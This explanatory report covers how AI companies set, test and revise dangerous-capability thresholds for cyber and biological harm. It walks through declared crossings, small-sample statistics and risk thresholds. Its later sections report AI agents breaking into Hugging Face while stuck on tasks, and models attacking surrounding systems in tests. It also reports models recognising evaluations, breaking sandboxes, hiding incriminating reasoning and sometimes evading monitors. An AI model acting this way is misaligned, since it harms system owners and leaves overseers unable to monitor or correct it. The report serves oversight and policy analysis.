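Training compute is only a first filter, so someone still has to find out what each model can do. AI companies test their models for particular dangerous abilities and promise to act if a model crosses a stated threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published such policies.

### From a harm to a safeguard

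A company starts by identifying a way someone could do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write down who the attacker is, which weaknesses they exploit, the stages of the attack and how much damage it does. Companies then look for the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a lot from it.

Suppose a gang wants to shut down a hospital group's computers and demand a ransom. It can buy stolen passwords and knows how to encrypt files, but nobody in the gang can get from an ordinary office computer to the servers that hold the patient records. The dangerous ability in a model is therefore moving through the network, which its developer can test by putting the model in a copy of such a network. Testing encryption would not help, because the gang can already do that. If the developer has misjudged what holds the gang back, a model could score badly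 on the test and still give the gang the ability it lacks.

To set the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. It calls each threshold a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar procedure and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can measure the ability behind it and the harm would not have been possible with the tools of 2021. It doesn't yet track self-copying this closely because it considers its account of the harm not developed enough.

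Companies don't test continuously, so they need a warning level below the threshold. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it completes 60 percent of the tasks in a test. If scores rise by at most 15 points between assessments, and a measured score can be 10 points too low, the warning level should be 35 percent. Google calls this an alert threshold. When a model reaches it, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. It may raise the alert threshold if it decides the danger is still distant.

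The main difficulty is predicting how fast scores will rise. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which the player breaks into systems to retrieve hidden strings, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). For a company using the numbers above, the first score would have been below the warning level and the second far past the danger level.

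Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, with tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the threshold. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had found that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead, and thought this was safe because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. As the previous section explained, abilities don't always improve that way.

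The last step is to apply safeguards, which OpenAI ties to two capability levels for each danger it tracks. When a model reaches the High level, the company must protect the model's weights from theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

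### One danger, three thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models* gives the full wording of CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the current version of CB-2. The table paraphrases each company's definitions.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
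|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them | CB-2: can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
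| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: significant risk at a lower level of ability than the critical one | Critical level: the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm |

The lower levels of OpenAI and Anthropic are similar, but a model could reach one without reaching the other. A model that helped a novice to make a known poison, but not to spread it, would reach OpenAI's High level but arguably not Anthropic's CB-1, which includes using the weapon. At the higher level, OpenAI's test is whether a model enables an expert, which is easier to meet than Anthropic's test of whether it can replace one. OpenAI has a separate condition for a model that does all the work itself.

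Google groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones, while OpenAI is still researching how to assess them. The September 2025 version of Google's framework sets the critical level at the point where a model would help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so this threshold concerns risk as well as ability.

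Because of such differences, "High" at one company and "CB-1" at another aren't levels on a common scale. A regulator who wanted to compare two companies' models would have to run the same tests on both.

### Declared crossings

A company often acts on a threshold before it is sure that a model has crossed it. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons, according to its *System card* (2025). Similarly, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it declared that Astra had them.

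A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of this material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined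 several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is good evidence of ability, since a model can't have memorised an attack on a flaw that nobody knew about. It is less clear how OpenAI generalised from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. OpenAI based its declaration on a judgement of several kinds of evidence, not on a single score. Later results make that judgement more plausible. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a related model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker rated as serious. The model also helped them build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

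The crossing led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development over several weeks, but the company then concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and began the release two days after declaring the model Critical. It limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities and trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring therefore still need to catch many attacks.

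The limits also have to work for more and more users. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to most of its paying customers, and it too met the Critical threshold, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Terra came out less than two months after the first model at this level, and OpenAI says it matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

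Anthropic has judged that several of its models reached the CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. In the spring of 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and in September it placed Claude Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds. Its confidence about CB-2 has weakened over time. In the Mythos 5 system card, published in June, Anthropic called its decision to place the model below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 in that model's card, "with some uncertainty".

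In a test of Mythos 5.2, released in November, experts had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

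Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. An exercise with no trigger value can inform a judgement, but it can't act as a threshold that a company commits to in advance. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic even declared in November that its research-acceleration threshold had been crossed before any model had crossed it, based on what it expected from future models.

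### Scores and real harm

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later round of tests, 6 of 10 attempts succeeded.

The range tests whether a model can string many steps together, but it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. If each step had a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, only about a fifth of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a success rate of 60 percent would fall to about 12 percent.

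A score can also understate the danger. A real attacker can help the model when it gets stuck, or give it far more attempts than the test allows. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were stuck on their assigned tasks, so low scores on those tasks would have given no assurance that the agents wouldn't do something dangerous instead.

In biology, the best evidence on the gap between knowledge and harm is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

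Models of that time already did well on written questions about virology. But keeping cells alive takes hands-on practice, and a novice has to know what to ask a model and notice when its answer is wrong. Written tests don't measure these skills. The trial therefore suggests that a company relying on such tests could place a model above a threshold for helping novices even though it would make little difference to them in a real laboratory.

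But nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95 percent interval for its effect runs from a drop of about 9 percentage points in the success rate to a gain of 6, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The models are now more than a year old, and the trial provides no evidence about CB-2, which concerns experts.

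### What ten attempts can show

The cyber range results also rest on too few attempts to be precise. At the 95 percent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with any true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 6.7 percent would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed three times or fewer equally rarely. Six successes in 10 are consistent with any true rate from about 26 to 88 percent.

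These ranges overlap so much that the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the true rate had been 45 percent both times, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. There is other evidence that models have become better at such attacks, but these two numbers alone are not enough to establish it. Counting how many steps each attempt completed makes better use of the same data.

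A result of zero successes is the easiest to over-interpret. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of about one in four. If the true rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. The table gives this one-sided 95 percent upper bound for larger tests.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate not ruled out |
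|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For many harms, even a 3 percent success rate would be far too high, because an attacker who isn't caught can keep trying. A company needs hundreds of attempts to rule out such rates, which is practical for an automated test but not for one that takes a team of biologists several days.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is clearly an improvement, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, so a reader can't work out how often Astra might still do it.

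All these intervals account only for chance variation between attempts. Ten attempts at one network show how reliably a model can break into that network, but even a thousand wouldn't show how it would do against a different one.

### Better prompts and full marks

A tester who uses a model badly will underestimate its abilities. If steps are independent and the model can't retry, a model that completes the 32-step range in 30 percent of attempts succeeds at each step 96.3 percent of the time. To complete the range in 60 percent of attempts, it would need to succeed at each step 98.4 percent of the time. A prompt or software tool that prevented just over half of the model's mistakes would therefore double its success rate without further training.

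Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Google says its tests must be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google does when assessing it. Underestimating a model is most serious when its weights are public, because the developer can't recall it if someone later finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

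Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure how much more the model could do. Developers have to keep writing harder tests, and in biology these increasingly depend on people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's public evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and noted that this evidence depended on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Exercises with experts are more realistic, but a company can't run them on every version of a model, so it will have fewer results from which to anticipate a threshold.

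Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic concedes this about Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### How much risk is too much

Even a perfect test of ability would not determine how much danger people should accept. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for setting that level explicitly and deriving capability thresholds from it. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Regulators of other dangerous industries already use such limits.

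As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If 200 groups a year would attempt one, and safeguards prevent nine in ten of them from getting help from a model, 20 groups still get help. To stay within the limit, the model can raise each of those groups' chances of success by at most 1 in 20,000. A company could work out which abilities would provide that much help and set its capability threshold there. If better safeguards prevented 99 in 100 groups from getting help, the company could accept a model that helped each remaining group ten times as much.

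Nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed. If 2,000 groups would try instead of 200, the limit on the success rate has to be ten times stricter. Experiments can't measure that rate directly, because it would take about 60,000 attempts without a success to show that it is below 1 in 20,000, and the novice trial had only 77 people in its AI group. An analyst can divide an attack into stages and estimate the success rate of each, but the errors multiply. If each of four stages is overestimated by a factor of three, the result is 81 times too high.

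Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung largely accept this. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. The reply is a good argument against using a calculated probability to decide whether to release a model, but a weak one against their proposal. Any company that sets a capability threshold has already made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how much help they need. If it writes those assumptions down, other people can dispute them. But people may also trust a precise-looking figure more than the guesses behind it justify.

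Current company policies define only part of a risk threshold. OpenAI specifies how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not how probable a harm of that size it would tolerate. Google decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google would judge the added risk of releasing its own to be probably low. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

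### Moving the line

Companies changed their own commitments several times in 2026, often when their models were close to the thresholds concerned. Anthropic built its original policy on what its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain ability. In February 2026, two weeks before replacing that policy, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its research thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The new version relies more on regular reports about the overall risk from Anthropic's models. According to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, it also separates what the company promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever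 its safeguards were inadequate, though a later revision makes clear that it may still pause if it chooses.

In May, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold, which had covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert members. A model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists to meet it. Anthropic says this better matches the danger it has in mind, since it regards scarce expertise as the main obstacle to making a new weapon. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that other kinds of help no longer count.

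thezvi is right that the change weakened the commitment, whatever the merits of the new definition. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. Under the old wording, it would have been much harder to accept the first half of that sentence and still deny that the model had crossed. Companies have to be able to correct a badly drawn line, and their understanding of how people make weapons should improve. But when a company redraws a line just ahead of its own models, it should say which of them would have crossed the old one.

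OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version still applied in October. It calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to decide what is adequate when a delay would hurt it most. Google, by contrast, added its tracked levels in April to catch significant risks at lower levels of ability.

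Governments have mostly left these choices to the companies. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose its thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears most of it.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now make a similar proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and say that society should decide where those limits lie. Each time a company's models were about to pass a limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether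 people can monitor what a model is doing. Such monitoring has been getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its new model Astra, reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try.
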